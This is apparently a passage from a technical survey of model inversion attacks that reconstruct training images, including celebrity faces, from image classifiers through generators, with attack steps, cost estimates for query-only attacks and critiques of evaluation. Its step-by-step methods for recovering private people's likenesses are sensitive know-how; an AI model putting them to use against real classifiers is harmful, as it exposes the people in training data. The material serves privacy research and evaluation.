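Without knowledge of the classifier's purpose, the attacker searches over pixels and minimises the usual objective, loss(f(x), c) + λ R(x).

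With that knowledge, the attacker first trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks that learn in competition. The generator G turns a latent code z, a short list of random numbers, into an image. The discriminator learns to distinguish these images from real pictures, and the generator learns to fool it. The attacker then keeps the generator fixed and searches for the code z that minimises

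loss(f(G(z)), c) + λ R(z).

The reconstruction is the image G(z) that the generator makes from this code.

Backpropagation first finds how each pixel should change to raise the target score, then works back through the generator to find the change in the code that comes closest to producing those pixel changes. If no small change in the code produces speckle, the part of the pixel gradient that would add speckle has no effect.

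For the digit attack, Basu and colleagues trained the generator on all ten MNIST digits and ten handwritten Arabic numerals. For the clothing attack, they used all of Fashion-MNIST.

### What the searches returned

The pixel search gave noisy images that people could not recognise, although the classifier gave them high scores for the target class. The latent search gave legible pictures. The published examples are:

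| | Pixel search (unrecognisable) | Latent search (recognisable) |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 5, 6, 9 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Clothing | trousers, sneakers, bags | T-shirts, coats, pullovers, sneakers, bags |

No digit appears in both columns, so readers cannot compare the two searches on the same digit. In the clothing examples, they can compare the searches on sneakers and bags. These examples cover six classes, although the paper describes a classifier with only five, so some of the pictures may come from a different network.

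Basu and colleagues present these experiments as preliminary and give no numerical measure of success, such as how many searches succeeded. Neither an evaluator nor a group of people judged the results. The pictures show that the latent search can return a legible digit, but not how often it returns the right one.

### Two repairs that did not help

Basu and colleagues tried to improve the latent search by adding an ℓp penalty on the code z, (Σ|z_i|^p)^(1/p). With p = 1, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the code's entries, and with larger p it depends more on the largest of them. They tried values of p from 1 to 6 and saw no effect on image quality.

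This result is consistent with the improvements that Simonyan et al. and Mahendran and Vedaldi got from penalising pixel values. The latent formula penalises the code instead of pixel values, and the generator produces character-like images with or without that penalty. The images were also already legible, so there was little to improve.

In the pixel search, they tried second-order steps, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. Near the current picture, the loss is approximately

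loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient and H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives. Setting the derivative with respect to δ to zero gives the step δ = −H⁻¹g. For an MNIST picture, H has 784 rows and 784 columns, or 614,656 entries. Basu and colleagues proposed to avoid computing the whole table by using conjugate gradients, a method that needs only the product of H with one vector at a time. The second-order steps did not make the images clearer.

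This is expected for a ReLU network. Within each region where the network is linear, the logits have no curvature, so all the curvature of the loss comes from the softmax. With six classes, the loss curves in at most five of the 784 independent directions, and the ordinary gradient already lies within those five. Curvature can change how far the search moves along each of them, but it cannot add a direction that leads towards a more digit-like picture. Basu and colleagues show only one second-order result, for the digit 5. It comes from a network with smooth sigmoid units, which does not have this restriction, but the image was no clearer.

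### Moving from one class to another

Basu and colleagues attribute the success of the latent search partly to the generator's possible outputs being connected. Real 3s and real 8s may form separate groups, with no real digits in between. But a generator is a continuous function, so gradually changing the code for a 3 into the code for an 8 gradually changes the image. The search can use the blended images in between, which developers usually regard as a defect, as a "tunnel" from one class to another.

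Their argument assumes that the generator is β-Lipschitz, which means that its output changes by at most β for each unit of change in the code:

‖G(z₁) − G(z₂)‖ ≤ β ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

If γ is the smallest distance between an image in one class and an image in the other, the codes for any two such images must be at least γ/β apart. For example, if the closest 3 and 8 are 6 units apart and β is 2, their codes are at least 3 units apart. Some of the codes between them produce images that belong to neither class.

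The inequality shows that a tunnel has a minimum length, but not that the target score rises along it, so a gradient search can still get stuck on the way. Pixel space is also connected, since any picture can fade gradually into any other, so connectedness cannot explain why the latent search did better than the pixel search. The more important difference is that the generator excludes most noise.

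Basu and colleagues also say that the search would fail if the latent space were disconnected. A single search would fail if it started in the wrong part, but an attacker could start one search in each part and keep the best result.

### Whether the generator already contained the answer

The generator had learned from pictures of every class that the attack recovered, so it could draw a 3 or a sneaker before the attacker used the classifier. The attacker needed the classifier only to match each of its outputs to one of the digits or items of clothing that the generator could already draw.

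This contribution is at most about 25 bits when six outputs must be matched to six different symbols out of 20, because there are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16 × 15, or about 27.9 million, possible matches. For five garments out of ten, there are 30,240 possibilities, so the limit is about 15 bits. By comparison, an uncompressed MNIST picture takes up 6,272 bits. The search may also have picked up something about the handwriting in the private data, but the experiment cannot show this because the generator learned from the same collection.

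An attacker with labelled pictures of all 20 symbols could get the same information without a generator by submitting the pictures and noting which ones the classifier recognises confidently. Both methods can give wrong results because softmax divides its scores among the six known classes even when the symbol is unfamiliar. In Arabic script, 5 is often written as a small circle, so a search for 0 could return a picture of an Arabic 5 with a high score. Basu and colleagues do not report how often such errors occurred.

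A list of classes can still be sensitive. Basu and colleagues describe an attacker who wants to learn what symbols a character reader uses or whose faces a security system can identify. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a developer has made a model forget one class, and the attacker uses inversion to work out which. The attack avoids pretrained generators because they rely on prior knowledge of the training data. But a leaked list of classes discloses much less than a leaked likeness, and the experiments by Basu and colleagues are evidence only that the list can leak.

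### Digit attacks without example digits

In *Rethinking Model Inversion Attacks With Patch-Wise Reconstruction*, Jang, Lyu and Yang (2023) object that many attacks on MNIST classifiers use part of MNIST as the prior. Other attacks use handwritten letters, but seven of the ten digits closely resemble a letter, such as 0 and O, 2 and Z, or 5 and S. Jang and colleagues say that attacks often fail on classes that have no counterpart in the prior.

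In *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion*, Wang and Kurz (2021) measured how much a prior of letters helps in inverting an MNIST digit classifier. They trained a generator to produce images that the classifier assigned to the intended digits, either with no example images or with a discriminator that had seen only letters. They then repeated the test with two extra loss terms that reward decisive predictions and high logits. Jang and colleagues used Korean characters as the prior and compared three generator attacks with a plain pixel search.

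| Attack on an MNIST classifier | Attacker's example pictures | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kurz, basic loss | none | 21.3% |
| Wang and Kurz, basic loss | letters | 80.0% |
| Wang and Kurz, extra loss terms | none | 62.0% |
| Wang and Kurz, extra loss terms | letters | 84.9% |
| Jang and colleagues, pixel search | none | 47.54% |
| Jang and colleagues, standard generator attack | Korean characters | 75.72% |
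| Jang and colleagues, variational attack | Korean characters | 94.25% |
| Jang and colleagues, patch method | Korean characters | 99.82% |

Knowing that the target reads characters therefore helps even when the prior contains no digits. Jang and colleagues' patch method has a discriminator that judges squares of 8 by 8 pixels instead of whole pictures. It can learn what pen strokes look like from Korean writing, while the classifier guides how the strokes fit together. (The method also uses the batch-normalisation statistics stored in the target, so not all of its advantage comes from the prior.)

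An attacker without a prior may also be able to compensate by attacking several classifiers at once. When Wang and Kurz attacked four MNIST classifiers together, using the extra loss terms, attack accuracy was 90.3% without example pictures and 89.5% with letters as the example pictures.

These percentages probably overstate how recognisable the images are. The pixel search scored 47.54%, far above the 10% expected from guessing, although Jang and colleagues describe its images as noisy. They measured precision, roughly the share of reconstructions that fall close to real images of the class. Precision was 0.0000 for the variational attack, despite its 94.25% attack accuracy, and 0.0316 for the patch method.

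The prior still has to resemble the private data to some extent. *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment* (Yang, Chang and Liang, 2019) attacked a classifier trained on five of the MNIST digits. A second network, trained only on the other five digits, learned to turn the classifier's scores back into pictures. It reconstructed the digits it had not seen fairly accurately, but did poorly when trained on CIFAR-10 photographs instead. This kind of reconstruction, like Mahendran and Vedaldi's, is an easier task than class inversion.

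Studies of a related attack, which reconstructs an image from a network's intermediate values, also find that example images help. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026), an attacker with as few as 100 example images did better than a white-box search without any, even when the examples came from different classes. But *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference* (2025) found that, at one layer of its network, reconstructions of MNIST digits were much worse when the attacker trained on letters or Japanese characters instead of digits.

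### What an attacker must know to read the result

Basu and colleagues defend their assumption about the attacker's knowledge by arguing that someone who knew nothing about the problem "would have no way to interpret" the result. For example, a pixel search on an MNIST classifier returns 784 numbers, which the attacker can't interpret without knowing that they are shades of grey in 28 rows of 28.

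This justifies assuming that the attacker knows the inputs are images, but not that the attacker has pictures of every candidate symbol. An attacker who knew only the image format could display the 784 numbers as an image and recognise a clear 5 without first guessing that the classifier reads digits.

Knowing a classifier's purpose can also help people interpret the images after the search. Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019), in *GAMIN*, tested an attacker who could only submit queries and knew only the dimensions of the inputs and outputs. They trained a generator together with a copy of the target, starting from noise and using no example pictures, then filtered and combined 1,000 of its images for each digit. Thirteen volunteers tried to name the results, knowing that they represented digits and that there were therefore only ten possible answers. They were right 55% of the time for softmax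 regression, but only 21% for the most complex convolutional network. For a simple perceptron, all of them recognised the 3 and only one recognised the 9.

For a query-only attacker, the strength of Basu and colleagues' defence depends on what the service reveals. *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble* (2021) argues that users of a prediction service can be expected to know its task, its class labels and the shape of its inputs, since the service exists for them to use. We can reasonably assume that an attacker on such a service knows its purpose. But an attacker who can read the labels "0", "1" and "3" already knows which symbols the classifier distinguishes, which was the main thing the latent search revealed.

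The labels can make inversion unnecessary when the classes are ordinary objects. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), an attacker who sees only the labels picks a representative for each class from a set of artificially generated pictures. Any generated picture of a dog will do for the label "dog", but the attacker can't get a picture of a private person this way from a name alone.

If a service hides its labels, the attacker may have to discover its purpose first. *GAN-based Domain Inference Attack* (2022) proposed querying the model to find out which of several known datasets most resembles its training data. Gu and Chen (2023), in *Adaptive Domain Inference Attack*, developed a version that works class by class and needs far fewer queries. Their attacker knows only the image size and the number of classes, and has a large collection of labelled pictures. The attack works as follows:

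1. Give every dataset in the collection, and every class within it, an equal chance of selection.
2. Draw a picture at random according to these chances and submit it.
3. Calculate how evenly the model spreads its scores, on a scale from 0 (all on one class) to 1 (equal for every class).
4. If the result is at most 0.83, treat the picture as recognised and raise the chances of its class and dataset. Otherwise, lower them.
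5. Repeat until the average for a batch of pictures falls to 0.83 or below.

With ten classes and the remaining score spread evenly among the other nine, a top score of 0.5 gives 0.78, which counts as recognised, while a top score of 0.4 gives 0.86, which does not.

Gu and Chen tested this on classifiers trained on random mixtures of ten classes, including digits, clothing, faces and animals, and removed those ten classes from the attacker's collection. The attack usually settled on related classes after 40 to 50 rounds of 1,000 queries each. They then averaged the pictures it had selected and used the result as the starting image for Fredrikson and colleagues' 2015 inversion attack. This raised the inversion's measured accuracy, but they judged the reconstructions with the target classifier, so unrecognisable images could also have counted as accurate.

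A query-only attacker can therefore sometimes learn a classifier's hidden purpose from its scores, using 40,000 to 50,000 queries. According to Gu and Chen, the method does not converge if the attacker's starting collection of pictures covers none of the target's classes.

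## Face classifiers searched through a generator trained on public faces

Basu and colleagues used a generator that had already been trained to draw every digit their attack recovered. In *The Secret Revealer* (2020), Jia and colleagues removed this advantage by training the generator only on photographs of people whom the target classifier had not been trained to recognise. The generator could supply only the general features of a face, so the attack had to recover a particular person's features from the classifier. *Confidently Wrong* (November 2026) still describes this method, generative model inversion (GMI), as the framework that modern attacks follow.

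### How the generator learns to draw faces

GMI uses a Wasserstein GAN. Its discriminator D gives each image a realism score, which can be any number, and the two networks compete over the gap

(average of D(x) over real faces) − (average of D(G(z)) over generated faces).

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a batch of public faces and a batch of random latent codes, and turn the codes into images with the generator G.
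2. Adjust the discriminator's weights to widen the gap.
3. Adjust the generator's weights to narrow it, by backpropagating through the discriminator to find which pixel changes would raise the realism score.

If the discriminator's scores average 3 for real faces and −1 for generated ones, the gap is 4. The discriminator could widen this gap just by multiplying all its scores, so the method limits how fast its scores can change between similar images. The public photographs don't need to be labelled with names.

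Jia and colleagues also trained the generator to increase the average of

‖F(G(z₁)) − F(G(z₂))‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖,

where F(x) is the list of values that the target classifier computes from an image before its final layer. Without this term, the generator might produce faces that the classifier cannot tell apart. All codes would then get similar scores, and the search would have nothing to follow. The drawback is that the attacker has to train a new generator for each target.

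### Searching for one person

The attacker then fixes both networks and searches for the code z that minimises

−D(G(z)) − 100 · log p_c(G(z)).

The first term penalises unrealistic images. It is needed because a generator produces realistic faces only from codes like those it was trained on, and a search can move towards extreme ones. The second term is the cross-entropy loss, which Jia and colleagues call the identity loss.

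Realism has more influence on the objective as the search raises the target's score. Raising the score from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the objective by 18, which can outweigh a large loss of realism. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 lowers the objective by only 0.9.

The target classifiers were trained to recognise 1,000 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, using about 30 pictures of each. The generator was trained on pictures of other people from the same collection. All pictures were 64 by 64 pixels. Jia and colleagues measured attack accuracy with an evaluator trained on the same 1,000 people, which correctly identified 96% of real photographs. They compared GMI with the 2015 pixel search and with a generator used without the classifier.

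| Target classifier | Pixel search | Generator alone | GMI | GMI, target in evaluator's top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% | 76% |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of about 75% over pixel search. This figure is the percentage-point gain in top-five accuracy against the face.evoLVe target, where pixel search reached 1%. The gain in ordinary attack accuracy was 46 points. The evaluator was based on the same published network as the face.evoLVe target, which may have raised the scores for that target.

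In the "generator alone" column, realistic faces drawn without the classifier never matched the target, so GMI must have extracted something about the target from the classifier. This answers the objection to the digit experiment. The pixel search again produced meaningless patterns. The target classifier assigned all of them to the right person, but the evaluator rejected them.

Jia and colleagues also tested an attacker who has a photograph of the target with the centre of the face masked. In this test, GMI reached 78% to 82% and the generator alone reached 34%, so the visible part of the photograph accounted for much of GMI's success.

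### Accurate classifiers and differential privacy

The more accurate classifiers in these experiments tended to leak more, and Jia and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. It concerns an ideal attacker who knows the true distribution of faces, p(x), and combines it with the classifier f by Bayes' rule to estimate p(x | c), the distribution of pictures of person c. If the attacker knows nothing else about the picture, the distance between the true distribution and the estimate (measured by KL divergence) is

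constant − average of [log p_f(c | x) − log p_f(c)].

The average is over real pictures of person c, p_f(c) is the classifier's average score for c over all faces, and the constant does not depend on the classifier. So the higher a classifier scores real pictures of c relative to p_f(c), the closer the attacker's estimate is to the truth.

However, the ideal attacker recovers a whole distribution, whereas GMI looks for one high-scoring image. Factors other than accuracy also affect how easily a classifier can be inverted. When Peng and colleagues retrained a classifier to change the direction of its gradients, moderate retraining made it less accurate but slightly easier to invert.

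The 2020 paper also tested differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit how much any one example can affect the model. A number ε sets the strength of the guarantee. Apart from a small allowance for failure, removing one example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 1.11 at ε = 0.1. Jia and colleagues could not train useful face recognisers with differential privacy, so they used MNIST digits. Even at ε = 0.1, GMI did better than a reconstruction based on public data alone, and strengthening the guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 0.1 sometimes made the attack more accurate.

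They explained that differential privacy hides whether a particular example was in the training set, but not what the examples of a class have in common. The mathematics supports this, because the factor grows to e^(nε) for a group of n examples. Each digit class had thousands of training images, so the guarantee is meaningless for a whole class. For a person with 30 photographs, the factor would be about 20 at ε = 0.1, which is a weak guarantee but still a meaningful one. The MNIST result is therefore poor evidence of how well the method would protect faces.

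### A distribution of codes for each person

In 2021, Chen, Kahla and colleagues changed both stages of GMI in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*. While training the generator, they ran every public photograph through the target classifier and recorded its scores. A stranger's photograph might score 0.6 for one private person and 0.3 for another. Their discriminator learned to predict these scores as well as to tell real images from generated ones. This pushed the generator to keep the facial details that the target uses to distinguish people. They also trained the generator to produce images that the discriminator labelled with high confidence.

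In the search, they replaced the single code with a bell-shaped distribution of codes,

z = μ + σε,

where ε is now a list of random numbers. The search adjusts μ and σ to lower the average loss over many draws of ε. Their reason was that a person has many possible photographs, but averaging also works against accidental high scores. Suppose a code of 1.30 scores 0.99 while 1.25 and 1.35 both score 0.05. A search for one code would accept 1.30, but a distribution spread over all three values has a poor average and would move elsewhere. Nothing in the formula stops σ from shrinking towards zero, though, which would bring back the single code. The variational attack by Wang and colleagues also searches for a distribution of codes.

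On a VGG16 face classifier, attack accuracy rose from 21% with GMI to 72% with all three changes. The per-person distribution alone gave 47%, and the new discriminator alone gave 35%. Together they gave 62%, and the reward for decisive labels added the other ten points. The 21% for GMI is lower than the 28% reported in 2020, perhaps because Chen and colleagues averaged over five runs, while Jia and colleagues kept the run with the lowest identity loss.

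A digit experiment shows an error that realism cannot prevent. The target classifier was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, and the generator only on 5 to 9. When the attacker searched for a 0, GMI tended to return a 6. The classifier gave it a high score because it had no class for 6, and the realism term did not penalise it because it looked like a real digit. An evaluator trained on all ten digits rejected these images, and GMI's attack accuracy was 8%. The changes by Chen and colleagues raised accuracy to 68%, and their attack could produce a 0 even though the generator had not been trained on any.

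### Plug and Play Attacks

Training a generator for every target is slow, and Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, avoided it by using a generator that anyone can download. StyleGAN2 draws faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and had learned from FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 photographs from the website Flickr. It first converts a random code into a second list of 512 numbers, in which separate features such as hair and age are less entangled, and then draws the face from that list. The attack searches over the second list:

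1. Draw 2,000 random codes and generate a face from each. Average the target person's score over the face and its mirror image, and keep the 200 codes with the highest averages.
2. Crop and shrink each face to suit the classifier, then crop it again at random, keeping 90% to 100% of the area. Adjust the code to reduce the loss, and repeat for 50 rounds.
3. Crop each finished face at random 100 times, keeping only 50% to 90% of the area and varying the proportions. Average the target's score over the crops, and keep the 50 faces with the highest averages.

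The initial selection matters because a search can reach a high score before it has changed the starting face much. Starting from faces that the classifier already scores highly for the target leaves fewer wrong features to correct.

The loss function deals with the same problem. With cross-entropy, the gradient almost disappears once the score is near 1, so a wrong nose or hairline may stay as it was. Struppek and colleagues instead used the Poincaré distance,

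d(u, v) = arcosh(1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)]).

Here u is the list of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and v has 0.9999 for the target and 0 for everyone else. If three people have logits of 12, 1 and −1, and the first is the target, the target's softmax score is 0.99998 and the cross-entropy is practically zero, but the Poincaré distance is 7.78. Halving the other two logits, to 0.5 and −0.5, barely changes the softmax score but reduces the distance to 7.11. The search can therefore keep changing the face after the score has stopped rising.

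The random crops serve the same purpose as in pixel-space search, and the final selection applies the same principle more strictly. Struppek and colleagues show three faces that resemble neither the target nor each other, all with scores close to 1.0. Under random transformations, their average scores fell almost to zero. This check needs only the classifier, so an attacker can run it without a photograph of the target.

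An ablation study measured what each part of the attack contributes by removing or replacing one part at a time. The target was a ResNeSt-101 classifier trained to recognise 530 actors and actresses from FaceScrub, another celebrity collection.

| Version of the attack | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 93.95% |
| No random crops during the search | 92.48% |
| No initial selection | 90.25% |
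| No final selection | 80.46% |
| Realism term added | 79.43% |
| Cross-entropy instead of Poincaré distance | 76.02% |

The loss function and the final selection matter most. The 93.95% figure covers only the quarter of the results that the attack selected as best, and about one in five of the unselected faces failed. The realism term, which GMI relies on, made the attack worse here. Struppek and colleagues had left it out because it pulls images towards the style of the public photographs and away from the style of the private ones.

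None of these steps can remove a wrong face that keeps a high score under every crop. A classifier needs to learn only enough about a person to tell them apart from the others in its training set, and Struppek and colleagues note that it may ignore their other features. If a beard and a high forehead are enough to pick out one actor among 530, many faces with both will score consistently well.

The attack remains a standard test. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (October 2026) uses it together with IF-GMI, a later attack that also adjusts values inside StyleGAN2. *Breaking the Black-Box* (Liu, Jiang and Lin, 2024) combined a ready-made generator with a gradient-free search.

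### The part of the gradient that reaches the image

Peng and colleagues explained geometrically why a generator helps. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and let J be the table of how fast each pixel changes as each number in the code changes. Backpropagation turns g into a gradient for the code, Jᵀg. A small step of size η against that gradient changes the image by approximately

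−η J Jᵀ g.

Every such change is a combination of the columns of J, which are the changes the generator can make at that point. Any part of g at right angles to all the columns therefore has no effect.

Suppose a picture has three pixels and the generator has one control, which brightens all three equally. If the pixel gradient is (2, −1, −1), its entries sum to zero and the control does not move, although a pixel search would change all three pixels. If the gradient is (3, −1, 1), its entries sum to 3 and the generator search changes every pixel by the same amount. The differences between the gradient's entries, which in a large picture would include most of the speckle, have no effect.

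In a real attack, the generator discards nearly all of the classifier's gradient. Peng and colleagues also used their alignment score to measure how closely gradients match the directions in which the generator can change the image. A random direction would score about 0.090 for a small generator with 100 controls and 64 by 64 pixel images, and about 0.058 for StyleGAN, which has 512 controls and larger images. The gradients of ordinary face classifiers scored only slightly higher. At a score of 0.1, only 1% of the gradient's squared length reaches the image.

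The search succeeds because the small part of the gradient that remains can point the same way from step to step. To strengthen this part, Peng and colleagues averaged the gradient over 50 altered copies of the face at each step. Speckle differs between copies and tends to cancel, while changes to the face itself add up. In an attack on a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, using Plug and Play without its final selection, cropping, flipping and slightly rotating the copies raised attack accuracy from 81.51% to 93.76% and took 1.6 times as long. Adding random noise to the copies gave 83.76%. In tests on smaller pictures with weaker generators, averaging sometimes made no difference or slightly reduced accuracy.

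The generator makes the result look like a face, but it does not ensure that the face is the target's. It can produce a wider nose or a narrower jaw whether or not that change makes the face more like the target's.

### When public and private faces differ

Most early tests took the public and private photographs from the same collection, which makes the attack easier. Jia and colleagues also trained a generator on PubFig83, a collection of 83 people in which more people wear sunglasses. Attack accuracy against a CelebA classifier fell from 78% to 48%. Rotating the public faces to level the eyes and cropping out the background raised it to 67%. These figures appear to come from the easier task with masked photographs, since the pixel-search results given for comparison match that experiment. The size of the public set mattered less, as cutting it from 1,000 people to 100 lowered accuracy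 by at most seven percentage points.

Chen and colleagues saw larger drops when searching without a photograph. Their 72% on CelebA fell to 36% with a generator trained on FFHQ and to 13% with one trained on FaceScrub. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) raised the FFHQ figure to 89% using a generator that also takes the target class as input, but its result with FaceScrub was again lower. The paper suggests that FaceScrub differs more from CelebA than FFHQ does because its pictures come from across the internet.

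Struppek and colleagues' measurements suggest the opposite. They compared the collections by Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features that a general image network computes. The distance from CelebA was 21.5 for FaceScrub and 59.5 for FFHQ. Chen and colleagues offer the more plausible explanation that many FaceScrub pictures are small or badly lit, or show only part of a face. A generator trained on clear pictures of a somewhat different kind may be more useful than one trained on poor pictures of a similar kind.

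Struppek and colleagues tried four attacks on a FaceScrub classifier, using generators trained on FFHQ. Attack accuracy was 13% for GMI, 6% for the attack by Chen and colleagues, 62% for the variational attack and 88% for Plug and Play. Part of the gap is due to the generators, because the two weaker attacks used a design made for 64 by 64 pixels that Struppek and colleagues had to enlarge. The variational attack and Plug and Play used the same StyleGAN2, so the 26-point difference between them comes from the search.

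They also used a generator trained on MetFaces, a set of 1,336 faces from works of art. Against ResNeSt-101, attack accuracy fell from 94% with FFHQ to 75% with MetFaces on FaceScrub, and from 83% to 37% on CelebA. They suggest that MetFaces is not varied enough for the generator to produce some people's faces. If no code produces a face like the target's, the search can return only the highest-scoring face available.

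*Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) argues that a generator trained without reference to the target gives realistic but imprecise reconstructions. It replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in stages. The paper reports that when the public and private data differed more, this attack produced more realistic images than earlier attacks and was about as accurate as the best of them.

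### Whether the face belongs to the target

Attack accuracy is the share of reconstructions that the evaluator assigns to the target person, so all these percentages depend on the evaluator. Jia and colleagues introduced a separate evaluator because quirks of the target classifier may lead it to assign an image to that person even when the image shows nothing meaningful. But they trained their evaluator on the same private photographs and for the same task as the target classifier, and most later studies have done the same. Such an evaluator may repeat the target classifier's mistakes, just as different networks gave the same labels to many of the 2014 fooling images.

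Distances measured by another network had already given a reason for caution. Struppek and colleagues used FaceNet, a face-recognition network trained on different data, to measure the distance from each reconstruction to the nearest private photograph of the target. On FaceScrub, the average was 0.72 with the FFHQ generator. They compared this favourably with 0.63, the average distance between two photographs of the same person. This comparison makes the attack look better than it should, because the first figure uses only the closest photograph while the second averages over all photographs. With the MetFaces generator the distance was 0.98, yet the evaluator still accepted 75% of the faces.

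Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, tested the evaluators directly. They gave Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose image and text model, each reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and asked whether they all showed the same person. On real FaceScrub photographs, Gemini answered yes for 94% of matching pairs and 4% of non-matching ones. The table gives the share of reconstructions that each judge accepted in some of the paper's 27 set-ups.

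| Attack | Private data | Generator trained on | Evaluator | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug and Play | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| Pseudo-label attack | CelebA | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| Pseudo-label attack | CelebA | FFHQ | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| Chen and colleagues | CelebA | CelebA | 73.13% | 69.53% |
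| Plug and Play | dog breeds | dog faces | 81.98% | 74.58% |

In the first row, Gemini accepted about 28 of every 100 reconstructions, and the evaluator accepted 27 of those. But the evaluator also accepted 65 of the 72 that Gemini rejected, a false-positive rate of 90%. If Gemini's judgements were correct, about 70% of the reconstructions the evaluator accepted showed someone other than the target.

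Similar acceptance rates can hide the same problem. For the attack by Chen and colleagues, the evaluator accepted 73% of the images and Gemini accepted 70%, but they often disagreed about which ones. The evaluator accepted 75% of the images that Gemini accepted and 70% of those it rejected, so the evaluator's verdict was almost no use in predicting Gemini's.

The evaluator rarely mistook a stranger's face for a target's. Ho and colleagues took random FFHQ photographs of strangers and gave each one a FaceScrub name. The evaluator classified the photographs under those false names 0.94% of the time, compared with 89.04% for Plug and Play reconstructions that Gemini had rejected. They conclude that many of these reconstructions contain adversarial features, which raise the scores of both the target classifier and the evaluator without making the face look like the target.

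Resemblance could explain part of this difference. An evaluator chooses among 530 people, so it picks the target if the face looks more like the target than like anyone else in the set. Gemini judged whether the face was the same person. A face with the target's age, hair and jaw could pass the evaluator's test and fail Gemini's without containing any adversarial features, while a random stranger would usually fail both. Photographs of strangers who look like the target would therefore be a better control than photographs of random strangers. The attacker has not recovered the person whether the face is adversarial or a lookalike, but a lookalike may still reveal some of the target's true features.

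The gap between the judges was only seven points for dogs, which fits this distinction because any typical beagle represents the class "beagle", whereas only one face represents a particular actor.

Gemini also makes mistakes. Ho and colleagues had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Against those judgements, the evaluator had a false-positive rate of 43.70% and Gemini had one of 15.13%. (In another table, they report 22.88% for Gemini on human-checked images and don't explain the difference.) Rewording the question also changed Gemini's acceptance rate for Plug and Play by about three points. The human check confirms that the evaluators overstate success, but 43.70% is about half the rate in the first row of the table. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the people judged a mixture of attacks and the researchers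 dropped the disputed images.

Even 28% is far above the 2020 result for the generator alone, which never produced a face that the evaluator matched to the target. The classifiers leak likenesses, but the attacker cannot easily tell which of the realistic faces are correct. Gemini's test requires four photographs of the target, and an attacker who already had those would have little reason to run the attack.

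## Searching when only scores or labels are returned

An attacker who searches through a generator doesn't need the classifier's gradients, because the generator runs on the attacker's own computer and the classifier only has to classify the finished images. Without gradients, the attacker must find by trial which changes to the latent code help, and every trial uses a query. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *From Head to Tail* that a commercial face-recognition query costs $0.001 or more, and warn that a provider can easily notice a long series of similar faces. Kahla and Chen note that some services limit queries per minute and others may ban heavy users.

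### What a gradient costs

Estimating a gradient numerically takes two queries for each number the attacker can change. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so one gradient costs 24,576 queries. A latent code of 100 numbers needs only 200. Over a search of 1,000 steps, that is 24.6 million queries against 200,000, or about $24,600 against $200. The generator therefore makes the search affordable as well as the result legible. (An attacker who wants only a high score can get one from raw pixels much more cheaply, as SPOOF did with 50,000 random changes, but the result is a fooling image.)

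Testing a few random directions, instead of every number in turn, lowers the cost further. Let L(z) be the loss for the image that the generator makes from code z, and let u be a random direction of length 1. Two queries give the slope along u,

s = [L(z + hu) − L(z − hu)] / 2h,

where h is a small distance. For a code of d numbers and m random directions, the estimated gradient is

(d/m) · (s₁u₁ + … + s_m u_m).

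This gradient estimate is correct on average but noisy. Its cosine with the true gradient, which would be 1 for a perfect match, is typically about √(m/(m + d)), where m is the number of directions tested and d is the number of values being optimised. Ten directions, which take 20 queries, give a cosine of about 0.30 for a code of 100 numbers and 0.03 for an image of 12,288 pixel values.

### Hill climbing and evolution

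Other searches never estimate a gradient. They change the code, query the classifier and keep the changes that help. Dionysiou and colleagues compared several of these searches in a system called Deep-BMI. Its generator comes from a variational autoencoder, a kind of autoencoder trained so that random codes also give plausible images, and each code has only 20 numbers. To attack a face classifier, the researchers trained the autoencoder on CelebA photographs converted to grey, without querying the classifier. The classifier was a convolutional network trained on the AT&T photographs from the 2015 experiments. In a second test, they attacked an MNIST digit classifier with a generator trained on handwritten letters.

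The simplest method, random sampling, draws codes at random and keeps the image with the highest score. Hill climbing changes one number in the code at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. Its adaptive version also adjusts the size of the changes for each number. CVT-MAP-Elites is an evolutionary search that attacks all classes at once. Like the MAP-Elites search that produced the 2014 fooling images, it keeps the highest-scoring image for each class, but it does so separately in each of 100 regions of the latent space.

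Twenty-two volunteers then named the digits, or matched the faces to photographs in a test modelled on the one from 2015.

| Search | Queries, digits | Correct answers, digits | Queries, faces | Correct answers, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, per class | 100,000 | 86.36% | 20,000 | 55.55% |
| Adaptive hill climbing, per class | 388 | 98.48% | 230 | 71.42% |
| CVT-MAP-Elites, all classes together | 20,000 | 100% | 10,000 | 77.77% |

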